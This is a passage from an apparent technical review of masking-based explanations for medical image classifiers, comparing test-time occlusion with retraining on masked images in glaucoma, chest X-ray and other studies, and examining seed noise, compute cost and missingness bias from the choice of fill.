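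Cluceru and colleagues call the drop for the rim considerable, which seems too strong. With 255 test patients, an r² of 0.44 has a sampling error of about 0.05. Comparing models on the same patients removes some of that error, but the order of the three drops (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03) could still be partly due to chance. The figures for single regions are further apart, so they support the ranking better.

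### The price of a full map

A sliding patch turns this procedure into a very large computation. Each of the 961 patch positions in the earlier example now needs its own models. With five seeds and an assumed two hours per training on one graphics processor (GPU), the cost is:

961 positions × 5 seeds = 4,805 trainings

4,805 trainings × 2 hours = 9,610 GPU-hours

That is about 400 days on a single GPU. Test-time masking covered the same positions on 4,765 images in about 76 minutes. Fewer masks make retraining manageable:

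| Masks | Trainings with five seeds | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 961 patches, stride 16 | 4,805 | 9,610 |
| 256 patches, stride 32 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| 10 anatomical regions | 50 | 100 |
| 3 anatomical regions | 15 | 30 |

The five full-image models that serve as the comparison add only ten hours to each total.

In practice, researchers test a few large regions. The Leuven study used 16 versions of the photographs for each of its two tasks, with one model per version for cup size and three for glaucoma, or 64 models in all. The number of models grows quickly when a team also searches for good settings. Cluceru and colleagues had 14 versions of their images, including some that scrambled pixels or showed only outlines. They tried 30 combinations of settings on each version and trained five models per combination, for a total of 2,100.

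Jain and colleagues ask whether retraining is always necessary given how much computation it takes, and some approximations take less by training one model for many masks. A well-funded laboratory could also complete the 9,610 hours of training in four days with 100 GPUs. The map might still be of little use, because the effect of a small patch can be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

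### Noise between seeds

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, measured this variation by training a chest X-ray model 50 times with the same data, settings and initial weights, changing only the order of the training images. They tested every model on 22,433 X-rays and calculated the range of AUCs for each condition, excluding the highest and the lowest. The range was 0.004 for fluid around the lungs, 0.023 for pneumonia and 0.067 for hernia, which was rare in the data. On a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, the ranges grew to 0.018, 0.054 and 0.082.

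More recent models vary too. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports results for four chest X-ray models after further training with three new seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less for two models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth. The fourth model had an AUC of 0.616 with the original seed but averaged 0.579 with the new ones. A researcher who trained it once on full images and once on masked ones could have found a drop of 0.037 even if the mask had no effect. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they are enough to show that relying on one is risky.

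Averaging over seeds reduces the noise slowly. If the AUC has a standard deviation of s between seeds, and each model is the average of n runs, then

standard error of the retraining drop = s × √(2/n)

With s = 0.005 and five seeds, the standard error is about 0.003, so a drop below about 0.006 is hard to distinguish from zero. The true drop might be only 0.001, because a 32-pixel patch covers less than half a per cent of a 512 × 512 image, and a model retrained without it can often use information from the surrounding tissue instead. Detecting a drop that small would take about 200 seeds for each position, or 192,200 training runs for the whole map.

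A map with 961 positions is also likely to contain false positives. If every true drop were zero, a test with the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate would still flag about 48 positions on average. Masking large regions takes fewer comparisons and usually produces larger effects, so it makes better use of the same computing time.

Studies often report only the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. Varadarajan and colleagues, for example, calculated their error bars by resampling the test images 2,000 times, which doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. This is a small problem for their main result, because the gap between the fovea and the optic disc is large. On the smaller test set used by Zech and colleagues, the variation between seeds was also well within the usual error bars for a single AUC. Training noise matters more when researchers compare two models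 on the same patients, because much of the error from the choice of patients then cancels while the training noise remains.

### No map for a single patient

The drop in performance after retraining on masked images is measured over a set of test cases, and it can't explain one patient's score the way a test-time map can. If the full-image model scored a patient's original image and the retrained model scored the masked one, the difference would reflect both the mask and chance variation between the two training runs.

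Those accidents have a large effect on predictions for individual images. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the highest probability the 50 models gave for a finding on a given X-ray was typically about 12 times the lowest. One patient's estimated risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of the test set, depending on the order of the training images. The AUC reflected little of this variation, because it can stay nearly constant while individual patients move up and down the ranking.

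Averaging the predictions of ten models cut the variation by almost 70 per cent, so averaging many full-image models and many retrained ones could give a steadier map for one patient. But the doctor wants to know why a particular detector gave this patient a score of 0.9, and that detector is at most one of the models in the average.

### The need for training data

Test-time masking needs a model that can score new images. Retraining also needs the original training images, their labels and enough detail about the settings to repeat the training. A hospital that has bought a detector usually has none of these.

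Outside researchers can face the same obstacle. Hemelings and colleagues offer 62 of their 64 models to other academics on request, but the two they trained on uncropped photographs went to a company, Mona.health. Varadarajan and colleagues described their methods in detail but could not release their code because it depended on proprietary software.

Too little training data can also make the maps misleading. When Varadarajan and colleagues trained their model on fractions of their dataset, its AUC was still rising at the full 6,039 photographs. The models trained only on small circles would probably also have improved with more data, so the AUC of 0.75 for a radius of 0.25 disc diameters around the fovea may understate how much information that area contains. In a study that hides a region, too little data can make the retrained model perform poorly and the hidden region look more necessary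 than it is. This can happen if the remaining signs of disease are faint, because the new model may need more examples to learn them than the original model needed for the obvious ones.

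## What happened when medical studies masked regions in both ways?

Two medical studies had the training data to use both procedures on the same images. Hemelings and colleagues hid the optic nerve head in retinal photographs, and Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs in chest X-rays and the optic disc in retinal photographs. In both studies, a model trained on full images sometimes did far worse on masked images than a new model trained on masked images.

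### Covering the optic nerve head

The Leuven photographs came from a specialist glaucoma clinic, where few patients have healthy eyes. From 37,627 photographs of 9,965 patients, the team selected 23,930 for estimating the size of the cup and 13,551 for detecting glaucoma, with 7,455 in both sets. A glaucoma specialist had estimated the cup sizes while examining the patients, rounding to the nearest 0.05. For glaucoma, the team used the clinic's diagnosis codes, which reflected lost vision, damage to the nerve head, and risk factors such as pressure in the eye. The team left out suspected cases, so the data lacked the borderline eyes that make screening difficult.

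Each photograph had the optic disc at its centre. Hemelings and colleagues blacked out a circle around it with a diameter of 10 to 60 per cent of the image's width, in steps of 10. They sometimes call these figures radii, but they define them as diameters in their methods section. The average disc was 23 per cent as tall as the photograph, and the average cup was about two-thirds as tall as the disc. The smallest circle fits inside a typical cup. The 20 per cent circle covers the cup but leaves a thin ring of the disc's rim, the 30 per cent circle covers the whole disc, and the 60 per cent circle has nearly seven times the disc's area.

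For each circle size, the team trained new networks on the masked photographs and also tested the full-image network on them. They then inverted the masks, leaving only the circle visible, and trained more networks on the resulting images.

#### Estimating the size of the cup

With 60 per cent of the image's width covered, R² was 0.37 for the retrained network and 0.17 for the original one, compared with 0.77 on full photographs:

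test-time drop = 0.77 − 0.17 = 0.60

retraining drop = 0.77 − 0.37 = 0.40

Training on masked photographs recovered a third of the test-time drop. The retrained network's estimates were off by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.079 using the full photograph and 0.19 for always guessing the mean.

With the 20 per cent circle, the original network's R² fell to zero, below the 0.17 it had with the much larger circle. Lost evidence can't fully explain this, because the larger circle hides everything the smaller one does and more. A black circle about the size of a cup, exactly where the cup should be, may have misled the network more than a mask too big to resemble one.

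Hemelings and colleagues suggest instead that the 20 per cent circle hid the edge of the optic disc, which the network needed. But in an average photograph that edge is still visible around the circle. The retrained networks' performance fell most between 20 and 30 per cent, where the mask would cover the edge. These networks may have used the edge to judge the size of the disc, which matters because larger discs tend to have larger cups.

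With the inverted masks, a network that saw only a circle 30 per cent as wide as the image had an R² of 0.77, the same as with the whole photograph. R² fell to 0.13 at 2.5 per cent and 0.01 at 1 per cent. The nerve head and its immediate surroundings therefore contain everything the network needed to estimate the cup, but the retina outside the 60 per cent circle was enough by itself to reach almost half the whole-photograph R².

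Although the measurement is defined entirely within the disc, its likely link to the surrounding retina is the layer of nerve fibres that runs across the retina into the optic nerve. This layer tends to be thinner in eyes with larger cups. The team also averaged gradient maps over the test photographs. As the hidden circle grew, the averaged maps highlighted areas above and below the disc on the side towards the macula, where the fibre layer is thickest and glaucoma most often does damage.

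#### Detecting glaucoma

For glaucoma, test-time masking and retraining produced similar results. The AUC was 0.94 on full photographs. With retraining, it was 0.92 with the 20 per cent circle and 0.88 with the 30 per cent circle, and it didn't change significantly as the circle grew to 60 per cent. (The AUC for the 60 per cent circle is 0.88 in the abstract and 0.87 in the results section.) The original network's AUC was at most 0.03 below that of the retrained networks, with the 40 per cent circle.

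The choice of measure probably explains part of the contrast with cup size, because a mask that shifts all the predictions in one direction lowers R² but not AUC. The tasks also differ, in that glaucoma leaves signs in several places, whereas the cup is a single structure that even the 20 per cent circle usually hides. Because the team gave each patient the highest score among their photographs, the AUCs are based on 723 test patients, too few for a difference of 0.03 to mean much.

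The original networks had also seen partly blanked images before the test, even without retraining. The team trained all its networks with cutout, a technique that blanks out random patches of the training images so that a network learns not to depend on any one detail. Those patches differed from the circles that masked every optic disc, but a network trained without cutout might have performed worse on the masked images, and the gap between the procedures might have been wider.

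On the external photographs from REFUGE, the AUC with retraining fell from 0.87 on full images to 0.80 with the 60 per cent circle. The drop of 0.07 was the same as in Leuven, and the AUC was again stable from 30 per cent onwards. The signs that the networks used outside the disc were therefore not specific to one clinic's photographs, although some of the REFUGE images came from the same model of camera.

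Hemelings and colleagues call their results the "first irrefutable evidence" that deep learning can detect glaucoma outside the nerve head. Age makes that claim less certain. Nobody under 20 in the dataset had glaucoma, compared with 82 per cent of those aged 80 and over, and retinal photographs contain a good deal of information about age. Ranking people only by the five reported age bands would give an AUC of about 0.78. The team argues that the networks probably made only limited use of age, because their AUCs were higher than the 0.56 correlation between age and glaucoma. But AUCs and correlations are on different scales, so the comparison is weak evidence for this.

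This objection applies less to the cup-size result. Age correlates with cup size at only 0.29, so a linear prediction from age would explain about 8 per cent of the variation, whereas the retrained network explained 37 per cent.

### Five versions of every image

Sourget and colleagues wanted to know whether networks classify medical images using parts that shouldn't matter. They made five versions of each image:

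- the full image
- the image with the organ hidden along its exact outline
- the image with a rectangle around the organ hidden
- the organ alone, cut out along its outline
- the rectangle around the organ alone

They trained networks on each of the five versions and tested every network on all five, giving 25 combinations of training and test images. Testing the full-image networks on masked images is test-time masking, and testing networks on the same version they were trained on corresponds to retraining. In the other combinations, networks trained on one kind of masked image classified full images or a different kind of masked image.

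The rectangles hide the organ's shape, which a mask following its exact outline would reveal. They also hide nearby anatomy. The heart lies largely between the lungs, so it stays visible when only the lungs are masked, but a rectangle around them hides most of it.

All the networks started from ImageNet weights, and the team updated only the last block of layers and the classification layer. This reduced the computation needed for training, but the earlier layers, which pick out edges and textures, could not adapt to the masks. The Leuven team, in contrast, updated every layer.

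#### Chest X-rays without lungs

The chest X-rays came from PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images, of which 93,203 remained after filtering. The networks were trained to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), and fluid in the same space (effusion).

When networks were trained and tested on the same version of the images, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle around the lungs hidden. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested with that rectangle hidden still had an AUC of at least 0.74.

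To see how much of this could come from basic facts about the patient, the team fitted simple models to birth year, sex and projection (the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body). Projection can be informative because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, from the front. These models had AUCs of 0.72 for effusion, 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.77 for cardiomegaly and 0.70 for pneumothorax. The networks given images without lungs did better, so they must have used more than a simple combination of those three facts, though the facts may still account for much of their performance.

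Most surprisingly, the full-image networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions. On the precisely cut-out lungs, their AUCs for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis were close to 0.5 or below it. These results don't by themselves show that the networks ignore the lungs or that the lungs hold little evidence of disease.

Retraining rules out the second conclusion. Networks trained on the cut-out lungs had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion. The effect of hiding everything outside the lungs therefore depends enormously on the procedure:

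test-time drop = at least 0.85 − about 0.5 = about 0.35 or more

retraining drop = at most 0.93 − 0.85 = 0.08

This is a bigger disagreement than anything in the Leuven glaucoma results, even though both use AUC.

The first conclusion, that the full-image networks ignore the lungs, is harder to judge. Sourget and colleagues think the results suggest that the networks depend on spurious correlations, meaning features that happen to accompany a disease in the dataset without being signs of it. They found examples in maps of single images. One showed that a pacemaker raised the score for cardiomegaly, although the heart also contributed. In images without lungs, the maps highlighted spots near the border with no obvious medical meaning.

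But showing only the lungs also changed the network's internal features more than hiding them did. The team compared the features that a network trained on full images computed for each masked image with those it computed for the original, using a measure on which 1 means the two point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 with the lungs hidden and 0.76 with only the lungs visible. This larger disturbance could explain some of the poor performance on lungs alone. The team warns that masking may affect features at the edge of the lungs and cautions against reading too much into the similarity scores.

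Once the team had enlarged the lung outlines by a factor of 50 on its scale, leaving more of the surrounding area visible, the full-image networks did almost as well as on full images. A doctor would expect this for effusion, because the fluid collects around the lungs and may fall outside a tight outline. When the team instead enlarged the hidden area, performance for most conditions held up until a factor of 100 or more, when the mask covered most of the image. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until none of the image was left, which is much harder to explain by fluid at the edge of a lung.

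#### What a radiologist could see

The team also gave 75 of the X-rays, in all five versions, to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the versions without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions. Both were in images with only the exact lung outlines hidden, and one was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view.

Sourget and colleagues take this as support for their view that the networks use features irrelevant to doctors. The comparison is suggestive, but it favours the networks. The resident had seen only ten practice images, whereas the networks trained on images without lungs had seen thousands of them. In that respect the resident was more like the network trained on full images and tested on masked ones. The resident also didn't know the projection and found even full images difficult. A sign that one doctor misses in a masked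 image could still be a real sign of disease.

#### Retinal photographs without the disc

The same team's results for glaucoma look quite different from those in Leuven. They used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs from three cameras, labelled by five experts. With matching training and test versions, the average AUCs were:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
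| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks did little better than guessing, as Sourget and colleagues would expect of networks that use the right evidence. But they did best with the disc alone. Hiding the rest of the retina raised the AUC by 0.10, so the retraining drop was negative. With so few photographs, a network may learn better when each one shows less of the retina, and it may also have learned from the mask.

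The team tested that possibility by enlarging the masks in one class only. For networks that saw only the disc, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0, because the networks relied on the size of the visible area rather than its contents. For networks trained without the disc, enlarging the hidden area in glaucoma photographs also raised the AUC, up to an enlargement factor of 150.

Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, though it affects how doctors judge the disc. A network that had learned to rate larger discs as more likely to be glaucomatous could do well on Chákṣu and then misclassify people whose discs are naturally large. The experiment shows that a high score for the disc alone is poor evidence that the network was using the cup. It doesn't show how much of the 0.78 came from size, because the team changed the masks by hand.

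### Setting the two studies side by side

| | Hemelings and colleagues | Sourget and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden region | Circles of fixed size around the disc | Exact outlines and rectangles |
| Full-image network tested on masked images | Yes, with the disc area hidden | Yes, with all four kinds of mask |
| New networks trained and tested on the same kind of mask | Yes | Yes |
| Networks trained on masked images tested on other versions | No | Yes |
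| Layers trained | All | Last block and classification layer |
| Images from elsewhere | Masked as in training | Full |

The Leuven paper includes the full-image network's results on masked photographs for both of its tasks, so Sourget and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the study tested networks only on the kind of images they had trained on. Their later study adds the remaining combinations of training and test images, including tests of the full-image network on the organ alone. The Leuven team tested its inverted masks only with retraining.

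The two studies' results for the retina without the disc, an AUC of 0.87 in one and 0.58 in the other, are less contradictory than they look. The Leuven networks were trained on far more photographs, and training could adjust all their layers. They also performed much better on full photographs, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.68. Faint signs in the nerve fibre layer are probably among the last things a network learns to detect, so one that performs poorly on full photographs is unlikely to detect them.

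The labels may matter too. The Leuven diagnoses drew on vision tests and other examinations, so they could include patients whose damage was easier to see outside the disc. The Chákṣu experts judged the photographs and also outlined the disc and cup in them. If they based their decisions mainly on those two structures, the rest of the retina would be less useful for predicting their labels.

The teams also interpret a model's success without the organ in opposite ways. The Leuven team takes it as evidence that glaucoma affects the wider retina, while the chest X-ray researchers take it as evidence of spurious correlations. Each interpretation is plausible for the images studied, but the AUC alone doesn't establish either.

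Tests on images from elsewhere could help, because accidental features of one hospital's images are less likely to work at another. The Leuven networks passed such a test with the disc hidden. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on 22,004 X-rays from an American collection and 18,000 retinal photographs from another glaucoma dataset, with these AUCs:

| Training images | Effusion | Cardiomegaly | Pneumonia | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
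|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Organ hidden | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rectangle hidden | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Only the organ | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Only the rectangle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The networks trained without the organ did poorly, as the team had predicted would happen if the networks relied on local quirks. But all these test images were unmasked, so a network trained only on X-rays without lungs was tested on X-rays with lungs, from a different hospital. Either change could explain its low AUC. Masking the outside images in the same way as the training images, as the Leuven team did, would have removed the difference in masking.

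### Newer studies with only one of the two procedures

Several medical imaging studies since late 2025 have masked regions carefully but used only one of the procedures. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, retrained. They used photographs of the ear canal and eardrum from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye, and covered the eardrum with a black ellipse before training networks to tell normal ears from abnormal ones. At its largest, the ellipse touched all four edges of the image and left little more than the corners. One of their four types of network had these AUCs on held-out images from the same source:

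| Source | No ellipse | Ellipse 90% of image size | Ellipse 100% of image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Ohio | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Türkiye | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

A network that can diagnose ear disease from the corners of a photograph is probably using something other than signs of the disease. When the team tested the Chilean network on the Ohio images, its AUC was 0.83 without an ellipse but 0.39 and 0.62 with the two ellipses. Near-duplicates were part of the problem in the Chilean data, where 52 per cent of the test images had a close copy in the training set. With the 90 per cent ellipse, the AUC was on average 0.26 higher for test images with such a copy than for those without.

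Xu and colleagues also found that a test at another hospital can fail to expose a bias. A model that used only one number, the variation in colour saturation across the image, had an AUC of 0.89 on the Chilean images and 0.87 on those from Ohio. They attribute the link to lighting and camera settings. Part of the link could reflect disease, since an inflamed eardrum also changes the colours in a photograph. If the cause is lighting, images from two hospitals can contain the same accidental clue, so a good result on REFUGE is somewhat less reassuring.

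The ear study can't show whether the networks trained on unmasked photographs use the corners. Testing those networks on the masked photographs would have given some evidence and required no further training.

In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) also tested each network only on the kind of image it was trained on. They trained two types of network on full chest X-rays, X-rays masked tightly around the lungs and X-rays masked more loosely. Tight masking consistently made the networks worse at detecting abnormalities. With loose masking, one type of network performed about as well on average as it did with full images, and it was better at recognising normal X-rays. This fits the finding from PadChest that the area just around the lungs is useful.

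Two studies from the summer of 2026 masked images only at test time and included a control. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests models that answer questions about X-rays in words. In 452 cases, it blacks out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease, and compares this with blacking out a rectangle of equal size, either in a far corner or in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. If the answers change more often when the marked area is hidden, the model seems to depend on what was there. The mirror-image position is the stricter control, because a corner may contain only background.

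*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) applies the same idea to ultrasound videos of the heart. The models estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A black hole in an ultrasound image could itself affect the estimate, so the study fills the hidden chamber with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. It then hides an equal area outside the chamber and subtracts:

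u = |EF(chamber hidden) − EF(full)| − |EF(control hidden) − EF(full)|

Suppose a model estimates 60 per cent from the full video, 45 per cent with the chamber hidden and 55 per cent with the control area hidden. The changes are 15 and 5 points, so u is 10.

Neither Hemelings and colleagues nor Sourget and colleagues masked an equal area elsewhere as a control. This would have been easy to add, but the comparison would have been fair only if a mask disturbed the network equally in both places. A black circle in an empty part of the retina doesn't look much like a cup, so it might have left the estimates of cup size almost unchanged while the same circle over the disc distorted them.

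## When does test-time masking mark a region that does not matter?

A model trained only on full images has never learned to ignore a mask, so it processes the fill like any other part of the image. If the fill changes the model's output substantially, the map marks the region as important even when the original content there is useless for diagnosis.

### A region with no information

Suppose a model computes a score s and converts it to a probability of disease:

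s = 4L + 6R − 5

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

L is 1 if the image contains a lesion and 0 if it doesn't. R is the brightness of some other region, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In every image, healthy or diseased, R is 0.5, so it says nothing about disease. If half the test patients have the disease, filling the region has these effects:

| Brightness of the region | Probability, diseased | Probability, healthy | Accuracy | AUC |
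|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original, or a matching grey fill) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0 (black fill) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 (white fill) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 50% | 1.0 |

Filling the uninformative region with black lowers a diseased patient's predicted probability of disease by 0.61. Erasing the lesion would lower it by 0.76, so a map of this patient would show the region as about four-fifths as important as the lesion. With a white fill, the region would appear to be slight evidence against disease.

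Accuracy falls because the model classifies every patient as healthy with the black fill and as diseased with the white fill. The AUC doesn't change, because each fill shifts every score by the same 3 points, which preserves their ranking.

The training images do not determine the weight of 6 on R. In all of them, 6R − 5 equals −2, so s = 4L − 2 and s = 4L − 6R + 1 fit equally well. Which formula a model learns can depend on its random starting weights. All three formulas give identical predictions on real images, but blackening the region has no effect under s = 4L − 2 and raises a diseased patient's probability to 0.99 under s = 4L − 6R + 1.

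A map based on AUC would avoid the false positive in this example, but not in every case. The formula s = 8LR − 2 also gives the same scores on all the training images. When the region is blackened, it scores every patient −2, and the AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The region still contains nothing that distinguishes one patient from another, but this model can't detect the lesion unless the region has its usual brightness. Neural networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways than a sum, so a fill can change their rankings too.

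### The glaucoma study again

A shift like this may be part of the reason why, in the study by Hemelings and colleagues, black circles wrecked the estimates of cup size but barely affected the AUC for glaucoma. One can estimate how large the shift would have to be. Suppose a mask adds the same amount, c, to every estimate, and the errors on full photographs average zero. Then

R² with the mask = R² without it − c² / (variance of the true values)

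With the 20 per cent circle, R² fell from 0.77 to zero. A shift of c standard deviations would cause this fall if c were √0.77, or about 0.88. Always guessing the mean cup size gave an average error of 0.19, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 if the sizes roughly follow a bell curve, so a shift of about 0.21 would be enough. The average estimate would move from 0.67 to 0.88 or 0.46, and R² would be zero even though the network still ranked the eyes as well as before.

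This explanation is an inference, and it can't be complete. The retrained networks also did worse without the disc, so some of the fall reflects lost evidence. The cup-size and glaucoma networks were separate, and may have responded differently to the same circle. The correlation between estimated and true cup sizes, which was 0.88 on full photographs, would help to settle the question because a uniform shift doesn't affect it. If the original network's correlation stayed near that level with the 20 per cent circle in place, a shift would account for the collapse. A correlation close to zero would mean that the network's estimates no longer distinguished large cups from small ones.

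The Leuven team's training may have limited the problem because it included random changes in brightness. In the worked example, such changes would make R vary independently of disease and so push its weight towards zero. But changing a photograph's brightness is different from blacking out its centre. The photographs also had black borders around the retina, so the networks had learned to deal with black at the edge, but not with a large black circle over the disc.

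### Crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons

In 2022, Jain and colleagues documented missingness bias in a ResNet-50 image classifier by blacking out small square patches in 10,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet. On the full pictures, the network's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 categories. With a random half of each picture hidden, they shifted towards a few categories, including crossword puzzle, maze and carton. The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Scattered black squares look rather like a crossword, so the network was evidently responding to the mask.

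The team also hid patches in order of relevance, which they judged from the network's gradients. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first. Once a quarter of the picture was hidden, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. Gradients are only a rough guide to relevance, so some of the patches ranked least relevant may have mattered. But losing a few useful patches would not explain why the network labelled so many different objects as crosswords.

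The bias also affected explanations from LIME, a method that hides random sets of patches, records the scores and fits a linear formula that gives each patch a weight. The team ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches between each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. Hiding the top-ranked patches also changed the network's predictions no faster than hiding patches at random. The masks disrupted the predictions enough to obscure any difference between a good explanation and a meaningless one.

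Masking with the average colour or random colours instead of black gave much the same results. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and people could still roughly identify the objects in a fully blurred picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more examples of a ResNet-50 giving masked pictures plausible but wrong labels.

These experiments probably overstate the risk for an ordinary occlusion map. The example images were missing 75 of their 196 patches, whereas a sliding patch hides one small area at a time and can't form a crossword pattern. The bias was also weaker with very large patches, which are closer to the masks in the glaucoma study. The ResNet's training images had only random crops and mirror flips, so it had not been trained on anything like the cutout patches used in Leuven. Jain and colleagues also found that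 blacking out patches affected the ResNet much more than a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

### A tumour that stays in view

Medical transformers can also have this problem, despite the transformer's better results. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to classify brain MRI scans as showing no tumour or one of three kinds. In one case, it correctly detected a tumour in the full scan and when only some of the relevant patches were visible. But when the researchers blacked out patches that didn't contain the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

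Masking produced the same skew across the dataset. It pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers spared the central patches, where they thought a tumour was most likely to be. This bias is harder to notice than the one in everyday photographs, because "healthy" is a normal result for a brain scan, whereas labelling a flatworm as a crossword puzzle is obviously wrong.

This kind of bias creates false positives all over a map. If hiding almost any patch lowers the tumour score, patches of normal tissue will seem to contain evidence of a tumour. In the examples Sridhar and colleagues show, LIME gave some weight to patches at the edge of the scan, where tumours are less likely. It gave those patches less weight after the team corrected the model's outputs for the bias.

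Lost evidence could still explain part of the skew. One of the three tumour types is meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain and is often near the surface, so a mask that leaves the centre visible can still cover the tumour. A tumour can also cause swelling or push normal tissue aside, and a mask that leaves the tumour visible may hide these signs. Some of the patches the team blacked out were already black, because MRI scans have dark backgrounds. Those masks changed nothing, so the average effect may understate what happens when a mask covers brain tissue.

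### A formula for missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each label with and without masking. They hide each part of an image at random, with a fixed probability, and calculate

missingness bias = Σ P_masked(c) × ln[P_masked(c) / P_full(c)]

P_full(c) is the share of full images that the model labels c, and P_masked(c) is the share of masked images that it labels c. The sum over all labels is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the shares are identical and grows with the difference between them.

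If a model calls half of the full scans healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

In the brightness example, the black fill makes the model classify everyone as healthy, so comparing the shares with and without the fill gives ln 2, or about 0.69.

Jain and colleagues instead reported entropy, which is highest when a model predicts every label equally often. If the predictions on full images are evenly spread across the labels, the bias equals the logarithm of the number of labels minus the entropy, so the two measures are equivalent.

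The formula doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose masking makes the model mistake 20 of 50 diseased patients for healthy and 20 of 50 healthy people for diseased. The model makes 40 more errors but still labels half of the 100 people healthy, so the bias is zero. The formula also ignores any change that doesn't alter the predicted label. A fall in the probability of disease from 0.88 to 0.51 would stand out on an occlusion map but wouldn't affect the bias.

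More seriously, the formula doesn't distinguish a distorting fill from lost evidence. Imagine a test set of 50 scans with tumours and 50 without, in which the masks completely cover 20 of the tumours. A perfect model would call 70 scans healthy, and the formula would give 0.08 even though the fill had caused no distortion. Leaving the tumour unmasked, as Sridhar and colleagues tried to do, makes the measure more meaningful. But it still gives only one number for each combination of model and masking method, so it can indicate that a map may contain false positives but not which regions they are.

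### Fills that look like disease

A fill can also raise a disease score by resembling the disease. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects black as a neutral colour for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma. A black patch on healthy skin could therefore raise a classifier's melanoma score. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that some diseases show up as something missing. In a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can appear as an area without the usual lung boundary or contrast, and a black patch over a healthy lung might resemble it.

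Both papers make these points about integrated gradients, which compares the whole image with a reference image, such as a solid black one, and divides the difference in score among the pixels. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about occlusion maps, although both methods face the same problem of choosing a neutral replacement. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a pressure recording from a diseased oesophagus, black, blurred and random references all produced false highlights outside the diseased area. Using a generated image of how the recording might look in a healthy person as the reference gave a cleaner map.

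The direction of the error depends on the model as well as the fill. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* includes a test that replaces each X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, then checks whether models report a particular finding. When three vision-language models gave an answer, it was always no. An image-only classifier gave a positive answer to 77 per cent of the questions with noise and 84 per cent with the cat. Covering part of an X-ray is a much smaller change, but it could also shift these models' answers in opposite directions.

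### Trying several fills

The simplest check is to recompute the map with different fills. In the brightness example, the uninformative region's value is 0.61 with black, −0.11 with white and zero with a matching grey, which is a good reason to distrust the black map. The model is more likely to rely on a region that stays important with every fill.

Agreement between several flat colours isn't enough, because they can share the same fault. Jain and colleagues found similar bias with black, average and random colours. The set should therefore include at least one realistic fill, such as inpainted tissue. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) used inpainting to test a model that answers questions about medical images and had been trained with black-filled masks. On questions about diabetic macular edema, hiding the relevant region still affected the model's answers when inpainting replaced the black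 fill. Inpainting an area of the same size and shape elsewhere had almost no effect. The result therefore doesn't depend on the black fill, although the model had already seen masked images in training.

Researchers can also test a fill on tissue that shouldn't matter. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) reports a test of this kind on a classifier that detects masses:

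| Images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 |
| Tissue inpainted in healthy cases only | 0.88 |
| Masses inpainted in diseased cases only | 0.83 |

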